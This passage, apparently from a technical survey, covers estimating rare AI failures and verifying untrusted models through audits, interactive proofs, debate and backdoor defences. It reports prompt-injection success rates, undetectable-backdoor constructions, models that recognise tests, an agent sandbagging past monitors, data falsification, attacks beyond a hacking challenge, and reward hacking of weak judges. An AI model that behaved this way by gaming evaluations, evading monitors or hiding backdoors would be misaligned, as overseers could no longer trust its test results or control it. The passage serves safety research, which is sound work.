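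Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply this idea while a model is writing. At intervals, they use the model's internal representations to judge which unfinished texts are most likely to end in the harmful result, and move the remaining budget to copies of those texts. All text still comes from the original model, and each copy counts for less than the text it came from, so a poor judgement makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. With a small budget, the search can still miss the harmful result completely.

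*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which are too small for ordinary sampling to be practical. Its method searches among the model's activations instead of among possible texts. The event it estimates is that the model's most likely next token on a random input is one particular token. This is simpler than a leak by an agent, which can depend on thousands of tokens and several tools.

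### Extrapolating from near-failures

A yes-or-no test usually gives the same result for an email that makes the agent leak once in 200 attempts as for one that never does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measured how likely each query was to produce the unwanted behaviour, and extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities.

They use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. If p is the probability that the riskiest of n queries causes a failure, they assume that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 emails has a 0.03 percent chance of causing a leak, so −ln p is about 8, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1.8 percent chance, so −ln p is about 4. The forecast for −ln p is then 2 for 10,000 emails, or a 14 percent chance of a leak from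 the riskiest one, and 1 for 100,000 emails, or 37 percent. Trying each of the first 1,000 emails once would most likely have produced no leak.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly with Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all combinations of sample sizes and models, 72 percent were that close. 34 percent of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries, gave forecasts that were too low 72 percent of the time.

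A factor of ten is a wide margin, since the actual figure could be one in 100 when the forecast is one in 1,000. But the rule of three gives no forecast for an individual query, and after 900 tests without a failure it still allows about 300 failures in 90,000 uses.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses extreme value theory. It estimates the risk of each query in a sample, then uses those estimates to forecast the chance that a new set of queries will include at least one whose risk is above a chosen threshold. For example, if one query in 100,000 is above the threshold, a set of 100,000 new queries has a 63 percent chance of including at least one.

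Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and the queries for later use from the same source, and their forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. They did not study users who adapt their queries to the model. They also compared their method with optimisation, in which a tester changes a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves. Optimisation can find failures too rare to occur in use, but it can miss common ones if the tester changes the wrong part of the input.

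Extrapolation works only if the riskiest queries in the sample resemble the even riskier ones outside it. Suppose the email agent leaks whenever a message contains a certain code word and almost never leaks otherwise. If no message in the sample contains the code word, the ten highest leak probabilities will all be close to zero, and so will the forecast.

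## Adversaries: when the system or its maker responds to the check

An agent that leaks only when an email contains a certain code word may leak on fewer than one in a billion ordinary emails, but anyone who knows the word can cause a leak with one message. An adversary chooses the input or the agent's behaviour with the check in mind, so a failure rate measured on ordinary email no longer gives an upper limit on the harm.

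The order of events matters too. If the company publishes its 10,000 test emails in advance, a vendor can build an agent that handles exactly those emails correctly and leaks on many others. The same emails would be good evidence about an agent that the vendor had finished before anyone chose them.

The company could face three such adversaries. Anyone who can write to the agent can look for an email that causes a leak. The maker can tamper with the model before handing it over. The model itself may behave differently when it recognises a test.

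### Users who choose the inputs

In a prompt injection, text that an agent reads, such as an incoming email, contains instructions meant to redirect it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra withstood 99.79 percent of such attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23 percent for its predecessor. If each attack had an independent 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker can learn from the failed ones.

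A more useful measure is therefore how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 attacks against Astra and estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5 percent of scenarios, compared with 27.0 percent for its predecessor. People wrote these attacks months before Astra's release, so the estimate shows less about an attacker who studies Astra itself.

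The company could add one filter to reject dangerous emails before they reach the agent and another to check the agent's replies. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also proves, under such assumptions, that in some settings no efficient filter can distinguish harmful outputs from safe ones.

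Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out a method that works for every model. Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof may behave in a contrived way, and the proof does not show that any model in use resembles them. Their broader conclusion, that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, therefore goes further than the proof. Part of the result also assumes the filter has less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues consider this realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model could replace the model and would also need checking.

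The result about outputs matters only when harm is hard to recognise, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. In the company's case, a paraphrased record is hard to recognise, unlike a copied phone number.

### Makers who hand over a doctored model

Suppose a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on past applications. But the firm might have built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, and could sell this service to applicants. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to introduce an exact definition of an undetectable backdoor.

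In their definition, a backdoor consists of two procedures. The first replaces honest training and produces a classifier and a secret key. The second uses the key to change any input slightly so that the classifier gives it the opposite label. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell classifiers made this way from honestly trained ones noticeably better than guessing. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for algorithms that can only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for algorithms that can read all the weights.

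Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a maker can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. They proved white-box undetectability only for two simple kinds of model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) later extended white-box undetectability to deep networks.

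| Source | What the verifier has | Models | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Queries | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Classifiers trained on random Fourier features, a fixed random transformation of the input | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
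| Goldwasser and colleagues | Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Finding a clique hidden in a random graph is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks that their makers obfuscate before release | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and two further restrictions | Certain lattice problems are hard |

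The two white-box results from 2022 hold even if the bank prescribes the training algorithm and supplies the data. The firm needs to control only the random numbers used in training, so an audit of the data and the algorithm would find nothing wrong.

Kalavasis and colleagues cover any training method, but they assume that honest makers also obfuscate their networks, rewriting them so that the weights reveal as little as possible about how the networks work. Honest makers might do this to protect trade secrets. The verifier then has an unreadable network whether or not the maker is honest. With a further assumption, the result extends to language models. Bogdanov and colleagues consider such constructions far from practical because the known methods of obfuscation are very inefficient.

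Bogdanov and colleagues study a different kind of backdoor, whose key lets the maker change an input substantially while barely changing the network's output. The maker could, for example, make a system treat two different images as nearly the same. The backdoor requires a network whose first layer compresses the input with a fixed random matrix and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. The inputs must also be whole numbers within a limited range.

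For these networks, even a verifier with unlimited computing power can tell doctored training from honest training only slightly better than by guessing, because the two produce nearly the same distribution of networks. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the verifier's advantage over guessing is roughly proportional to √(m/n). This is possible because honestly trained networks of this kind also contain pairs of inputs with nearly equal outputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. A dishonest maker knows how to produce such pairs, and the verifier can learn almost nothing from the weights about whether the maker can do so.

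The earlier arguments from intractability leave open whether a particular network is hard to verify. These theorems show that a dishonest maker can deliberately choose one that is. The maker can do this with cryptography, which uses problems that are hard for almost every randomly chosen instance, not only in the worst case. Nobody has proved that such problems must exist if P and NP differ, so the theorems need a stronger assumption.

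Undetectable backdoors would also limit robustness certificates. If a training method normally produced robust classifiers but allowed such a backdoor, a fast and sound verifier could almost never certify the honest classifiers, because certifying them would distinguish them from the backdoored ones.

All of these results depend on assumptions, and a widely used assumption can turn out to be false, as the Exponential Time Hypothesis did in October 2026. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the newer post-quantum standards are not affected. Bogdanov and colleagues rely on the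 same source of hardness as post-quantum cryptography. The black-box result of 2022 would still hold if any particular signature scheme failed, as long as another secure one exists.

If an assumption failed, the proof that verifiers cannot find backdoors would no longer hold, though verifiers would not automatically gain a way to find them. The theorems show that a clean inspection cannot rule out a backdoor, not that any vendor has planted one.

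### Models that recognise tests

Even an honest vendor can deliver a model that behaves differently when someone tests it. To do so, the model must first be able to recognise a test, an ability called evaluation awareness. Researchers measure this by asking the model directly, reading its written reasoning, or examining its activations.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The leading commercial models did much better than chance. The four open models had a 78% to 81% probability of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, compared with 50% for guessing.

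These models had been asked to look for signs of a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, instead counted how often Astra mentioned unprompted in its reasoning that it was being evaluated. According to the system card, Astra did so in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at maximum effort. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo concluded that, given Astra's high awareness of being evaluated and the short time for testing, such low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

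OpenAI tried to make a test more realistic by using 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI agents. Astra continued each task from a point in the original conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. Several other models had produced the original conversations, so part of the difference from them may come from Astra itself rather than from flaws in the simulation. When a judge model compared a real run with Astra's simulated one, it picked the simulated run as the real one 42.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected if the simulation were perfect.

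Astra received 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol in this simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned being tested, the difference was about 57 percent. The improvement is therefore not explained by the models' stated awareness of being tested, though unstated awareness could still explain it.

Anthropic looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in its model Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviewed transcripts of safety tests, and a judge model scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. 43 percent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026)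 gives these figures and objects that Anthropic did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The percentages from Apollo, OpenAI and Anthropic are not comparable, because each measures something different on different tasks. Some measurements may not detect awareness at all. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examined probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. A standard probe labelled 94.5 percent of ordinary requests as tests after the researchers rewrote them in a benchmark format, such as multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on examples in which format and purpose varied separately made this mistake only 7.2 percent of the time. The standard probe therefore mainly detected a prompt's format, although the activations also contained information about its purpose.

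### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) trained models further on texts describing how evaluations work. Großmann reports that these models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. A benchmark score can therefore improve because a model has learned about benchmarks. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), this may happen even when the model never mentions being tested, so deleting the transcripts that mention a test would not correct the score.

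Other researchers edit a model's reasoning to see whether thoughts about testing affect what the model does next. The same paper summarises two such studies with different results. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing these thoughts changed how often models acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

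*Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) cut off models' reasoning just before a sentence about being tested and let the models continue. In the most closely matched comparison, sentences that described the task as a safety test were associated with 3.9 percentage points more refusals. For sentences that described it as a test of ability, the difference was 0.8 points, which could be chance. Even in this comparison, the two groups of continuations differed in other ways, which may account for some of the difference in refusals.

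The effect may be larger in newer models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models had an opportunity to cheat on a task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only slightly, from 57 to 53 percent for Fable 5.1. The author calls the result very tentative, and the experiment tested only one task and one wording.

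Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. It often wrote that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, the test overstates the danger. But the institute notes that, in earlier incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before they exceeded their instructions. A model that believes it is in a simulation may therefore be wrong and do real harm.

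### Strategy or sensitivity to context

A model can behave better in tests without planning to pass them. It may have learned that questions in a certain format usually call for a cautious answer, much as people write more formally on an exam than in a text message. A strategic model would work out that someone is checking it and choose the behaviour that leads to the result it prefers, such as its own release. Deckenbach and colleagues' finding fits both explanations. Their models may have learned what evaluators want to see, or only that prompts of a certain kind are usually answered with refusals.

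Rewording the cue can help distinguish a strategic model, which should respond to any convincing sign of a test, from a merely sensitive one, which may respond only to familiar phrases. A small Llama model, for example, stopped giving the right labels when Santos-Grueiro reworded its instructions. The experiment with Fable 5.2 would be stronger evidence of strategy if many wordings had the same effect. Even then, the model might not be acting strategically, because a line about measuring behaviour may make it clearer that the user does not want shortcuts.

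A tester can also vary what the test rewards. Suppose the company tells the email agent that it is being tested on speed and that nobody will check for leaks. The agent will probably stay careful if it is careful merely because the situation resembles a test, but it has a reason to be less careful if its aim is to pass.

Written reasoning sometimes gives more direct evidence. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model acts on its reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor it, in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. The company uses another model to search the reasoning for such cases, but acknowledges that this cannot establish what caused the action. In a separate post on such reasoning, OpenAI says it may be hard to tell whether a model pursues the grade for its own sake or as a means to something else, and that the reasoning may not stay readable as training continues.

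Experiments in which researchers ask a model to behave strategically show only that it can. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without setting off the monitors designed to catch this. That result makes a good record less reassuring, but it is not evidence that Astra underperforms without being asked.

The difference between strategy and sensitivity hardly matters when interpreting a finished test. Santos-Grueiro's argument about cues applies to both. An email agent that is careful because the test emails are tidily formatted can produce the same results as one that is careful as a strategy for passing.

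The difference affects what the company should do next. If the agent reacts to tidy formatting, the company can test it with untidy emails or watch its first 10,000 real ones. Leaks will then appear at their usual rate, and the rule of three applies again. A strategic agent could look for other signs of a test once the formatting is gone. It could also behave well on the first 10,000 real emails and wait until a leak served its purpose, so the rule of three gives no upper limit on how often it will leak later.

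The forum post *a framework for eval awareness* points out that a strategic agent trying to misbehave without being caught has to recognise real use as well as tests, and has to know how reliable its own judgement is. The rates at which models recognise tests do not measure this. An agent that took every email for a test would recognise all the tests, but it would never feel sure that nobody was checking.

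## Methods for adversaries: random audits, interactive proofs and debate

A strategic agent can pass any number of tests and still leak a record later. The company can therefore check the messages the agent writes, choosing which ones to check only after the agent has written them. For some claims, the company can also demand evidence that would almost certainly expose a lie, no matter how clever the liar is.

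### Random audits

Suppose the agent writes N messages, one of them leaks a record, and an employee reads n of the messages at random. The chance of missing the leak is 1 − n/N. If the employee reads 100 of 10,000 messages, this chance is 99 percent. To lower it to 5 percent, the employee would have to read 9,500.

Audits work much better against repeated leaks. If 300 of the 10,000 messages leak, a 1 percent audit misses all of them only about 5 percent of the time. This is the rule of three again, and here it holds even against a strategic agent. The agent cannot save its leaks for unchecked messages, because the messages to check are chosen only after it has written them all. Audits therefore suit claims about what share of an agent's past actions were bad, provided that the employee recognises a leak when reading it.

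An audit that would probably miss a leak can still deter one. If a leak is worth G to the vendor and detection costs the vendor L, a 1 percent audit makes leaking unprofitable when L is more than 99 times G. If the vendor would gain $10,000 from a leak, for example, a contract can set the fine at $1 million. It is much less clear what would deter a model. Retraining or shutdown can deter a model only if its goals extend beyond the leak, so neither would deter a model that achieves its aim with one message.

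The company can also use its 100 checks on the messages where a leak would do the most damage. If only 100 messages have attachments, reading those will catch anyone who attaches the whole customer table. An agent that knows this rule can put records in the text of its messages instead, so some of the checks should stay random.

### Interactive proofs

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it does not trust. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in 1985, and László Babai did so independently the same year. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) gives the usual definition. The prover has unlimited computing power, while the verifier must work in polynomial time but can toss coins. The proof system is complete if an honest prover almost always convinces the verifier of a true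 claim. It is sound if no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

A standard example is proving that two graphs differ by more than the names of their points. If only the names differ, a prover can show this by listing which point corresponds to which. Nobody knows a similarly short certificate that always works when the graphs differ in structure, because it would have to rule out every possible matching. The company's claim that no email causes a leak is similar, because proving it means ruling out every possible email that could cause one.

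The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, renames its points at random and sends the result to the prover. The prover must say which graph it came from. If the graphs really differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, a renamed copy of one looks just like a renamed copy of the other, so the prover can only guess and is right half the time. A cheating prover passes 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

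Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, a result known as IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes coNP, so the theorem covers the claim that no email of limited length makes an agent leak within a limited number of steps.

The main technique behind such proofs is to turn a claim about every input into a claim about a sum. Suppose an email consists of two bits, x and y, and the agent leaks if x = 1 and y = 0. The expression x(1 − y) is 1 for that email and 0 for the other three, so the sum of its four values is the number of leaks. The correct sum is 1, but a dishonest vendor claims it is 0.

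The company asks the vendor to add up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and send the result as a formula in x. The correct formula is x. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 1, which would expose the lie, so the vendor has to send the formula for a different straight line. Two different lines meet at most once. The company picks a random number r from about a million possibilities and asks the vendor to justify the formula's value at x = r. Unless the lines meet at x = r, the vendor must defend another false claim.

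In the second round the vendor sends a formula in y, and the company picks a random value s for y. It then calculates r(1 − s) itself and compares the result with the vendor's formula. The vendor escapes with a probability of at most about two in a million. (All calculations use remainders after division by a prime of about a million, which keeps the numbers small.)

An email of 1,000 bits would take about 1,000 rounds, and the company would still evaluate the full expression only once, but the vendor would have to add up 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. The theorem limits only the verifier's work, so no vendor could produce the proof this way for a large network. The method is practical when the prover can do the calculation. For example, *iSMC* (2026) presents a model checker (a program that searches the states a modelled system can reach) that certifies its answers by interactive proof.

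The company needs soundness against every prover, because an adversary will choose whichever strategy works best. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sorts earlier work by whether a guarantee limits false acceptance for every strategy or only the average error over a set of tasks. In the graph example, the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's coin tosses, so it holds even if the prover is far more intelligent than the verifier.

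### When the claim depends on human judgement

Often only a person can answer the company's question about a message, such as whether a paraphrase reveals who a customer is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult a black box, which is how they model human judgement. In the example with two bits, the company had to evaluate x(1 − y) at random numbers such as x = 5,310, which correspond to no email. An explicit formula has a value there, but a person can judge only real messages, so the same check doesn't work with human judgement.

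*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that a single untrusted prover is still enough if the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same when a small share of the human answers change. Suppose the agent sorts 10,000 complaints by subject and reports that most concern late deliveries. Suppose also that the report would stay the same if any 5 percent of the labels were different. The agent first commits to all its labels. An employee then checks 60 of them at random, which exposes an error with 95 percent probability if more than 5 percent of all the labels are wrong. An interactive proof verifies that the agent counted the labels correctly.

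The claim that none of 10,000 messages leaks a record is not robust, because a single leak would make it false. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method works for all computations with a black box. When the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all, because a random sample can miss one wrong answer just as a random audit can miss a single leak.

### Debate

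A second AI system that looks for errors can save the verifier this work. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two models to argue for different answers to a question before a human judge. The models take turns making short statements in a zero-sum game, and the judge picks the winner.

In a debate about the email log, one model, Alice, claims that none of the 10,000 messages leaks a record. A second model, Bob, replies that message 7,312 does. An employee reads that message and decides who wins. If Bob can find the leak, the company has to check only one message, instead of the thousands a random audit would require.

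Debate can also settle questions that can't be answered by looking at a single item. Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below one million, one more than the true number. She also has to state how many lie in each half of the range. If these two counts add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then does the same for that half, and they repeat this until only one number is left, after about 20 rounds. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and whether the last number is prime.

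Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, such debates let a polynomial-time judge settle every question in PSPACE. Unlike IP = PSPACE, this result still holds when the judge can consult a black box. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate how little the judge has to read. If Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation of a billion simple logical steps, Bob needs about 30 bits to point to a wrong one. The judge reads those 30 bits and three more, for that step's result and its two inputs.

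These guarantees require an honest debater who can find the flaw and will reveal it. Chen and colleagues doubt this is realistic, since two models may differ in ability and neither is necessarily truthful. If Alice and Bob are copies of a model whose goal is to get the leak through, Bob can stay silent. Irving and colleagues state the more basic assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that only experiments can show where it holds.

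Debate works best for claims that an argument can reduce to one small point that a person will judge correctly. Claims that a particular message, contract or piece of code is acceptable often have this form. The claim that no possible email causes a leak also has this form, since Bob can name an email and the company can run the agent on it. But Bob has to find that email first, so an honest Bob will lose if the vendor planted a backdoor that nobody can feasibly find without the key.

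### Errors buried in a long argument

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no remedy for this.

The standard example is a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly on an ordinary computer. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which one, and he loses if he challenges the wrong range. Alice doesn't know where the error is either, so she can produce the argument with almost no computation.

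Doubly efficient debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2023) avoids the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. The honest side can always win with a polynomial amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. In the example, Alice would have to list every possible factor and show that none divides the number. That list is far too long to write out, so she cannot make her argument.

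The same requirement excludes some honest arguments. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument may be too long for an AI system to produce in a form that a person can judge, even when it is short in a form that another AI system can judge.

In a doubly efficient debate, the number of human answers the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can be large. One answer is enough for a step that people always agree about. When people disagree, Alice has to predict what share of them would accept the step, and the judge has to estimate that share by asking people. With the constants in the published protocol, one such step would take about 20 million answers, even when the final result depends only weakly on any one judgement.

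In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep the short, branching arguments but change Bob's task. Alice still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob now estimates how likely each is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then choose one of these claims and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim, and in the last round the judge compares Bob's estimate with a human answer.

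Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90 percent chance of being true. Alice can do no better than pick one at random. That claim is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points and Alice earns little. Bob can win without finding the error, because his estimates make her overall claim doubtful.

According to the main theorem, an honest Bob can limit a dishonest Alice's average gain with computing effort loosely comparable to hers, although his effort grows exponentially with the number of claims into which she divides each step. An honest Alice can win only if she knows the answers to her smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about each claim leave the conclusion nearly certain. For example, if two thirds of many studies find that a drug works, errors in a few of them will not change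 what the majority found. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made the theorem wrong, but a July 2026 revision corrected the error.

The email rule is not stable in this way. If Alice argues that ten batches of messages are all free of leaks, and Bob gives each batch a 95 percent chance of being leak-free, the chance that all ten are could be as low as 50 percent. Alice may therefore lose the debate even when her claim is true. This is less dangerous for the company than accepting a false claim, but it may lead the company to reject safe agents.

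### Experiments with debate

The theorems assume that the judge decides the final small point correctly, or at least without a systematic bias that a debater can exploit. Several experiments from 2026 examine how actual judges perform.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), human judges chose between two statements about little-known technologies before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after). The gain from debate is large, but guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Groups of judges did better when their votes were weighted by confidence,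 rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

AI judges benefited less consistently. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be due to chance.

Rhetoric also affects human judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, extra length or repeated emphasis on its opening facts. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The team had kept only manipulated debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so unfiltered rhetoric might have less effect. However, training a model to win debates would also select for rhetoric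 that changes verdicts.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker AI judge recognise wrong answers to programming and logic problems. Compared with hearing only the model that gave the answer, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the criticism instead of repeating it. Further rounds after the critic's first statement added little.

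Those experiments used finished models, whereas *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. With a critic, its accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed near that level. A model trained with the true answers reached 77.3 percent.

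This worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Debate therefore made this judge harder to fool, but it didn't provide soundness against every strategy. The researchers had to notice that the critic was exploiting length and change the rules to stop it.

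### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit and colleagues proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an interactive proof along with each answer. A fixed verifier program checks the proof and rejects the answer if the proof fails. Chen and colleagues note that soundness is as strong as in other interactive proofs, so even a badly trained or malicious model has only a small probability of getting a wrong answer accepted. Only completeness depends on training, because the model may fail to prove some of its correct answers.

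Suppose a model outputs 21 as the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. It can also output the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier checks this equation and confirms that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide the right-hand side, and therefore 21, so no larger one exists. The verifier doesn't need to know how the model found the answer.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) states that this method applies to computations that already have interactive proofs. An email agent could prove that it added up an invoice correctly, but not that its reply was tactful. Each proof also covers only one answer, so a model that proves every sum it calculates may still send the customer table to a stranger.

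### Proofs that a stated model produced an output

A company that rents its agent cannot see whether the vendor runs the model that the company tested or a cheaper one. To let the company check, the vendor can first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each output, the vendor sends a proof that the committed weights produce this output from the company's input. This is called a zero-knowledge proof because it reveals nothing else about the weights.

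Researchers now design such systems for large models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a framework designed to support DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The size of the proof and the time to check it do not grow with the model. Wang's *NanoZK* (2026) instead proves that a language model's calculation is correct layer by layer.

Most short proofs of this kind are sound only against provers with limited computing power. *State of the Art Report* (2023) calls them arguments to distinguish them from true interactive proofs. Arguments depend on cryptographic assumptions, and a prover that could break these assumptions could forge a proof.

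The claim has to be about an exact calculation, such as "these weights, given this email, produce this reply". Proving it prevents the vendor from swapping models after the test, so the company's test results still apply to the model it is using. The proof doesn't show that the reply is harmless, and the vendor can give valid proofs for a model with a backdoor. It also doesn't cover anything else the vendor's computers do, such as copying the customer's email to another server.

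*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends the approach to training, where the claim to be proved is that a stated training procedure produced certain weights. To rule out the white-box backdoors described in 2022, the proof would also have to show that the random numbers used in training came from a source the maker does not control.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if nobody can detect a backdoor, the company may be able to use the model in a way that makes the backdoor useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that the company can do this for some tasks using only the model's outputs.

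Suppose a model is supposed to multiply a number by 5 and return the remainder after division by 101. The attacker has planted an error at 7, and the model is right for the other 100 possible inputs. To get the answer for 7 without querying it directly, the company picks a random number, say 50, and queries the model on 50 + 7 = 57 and on 50. The model returns 83 and 48, and the difference, 35, is the correct answer for 7.

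Each of the two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the attacker cannot aim the error at either one. The difference is therefore wrong at most about 2 percent of the time, whichever input the attacker chose. If the company repeats this 15 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of an error is below one in a billion.

The method works because the correct answers follow a known rule. In this example, the answer for 7 is the answer for 57 minus the answer for 50. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the method depends on properties of the correct answers, which the attacker cannot change, and not on properties of the model. It therefore suits tasks where the answer for one input follows from the answers for other, random-looking inputs. Nobody knows such a rule for emails, so the company cannot work out the right reply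 to a customer by combining the agent's replies to two random messages.

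## Missing specifications and wrong models of the environment

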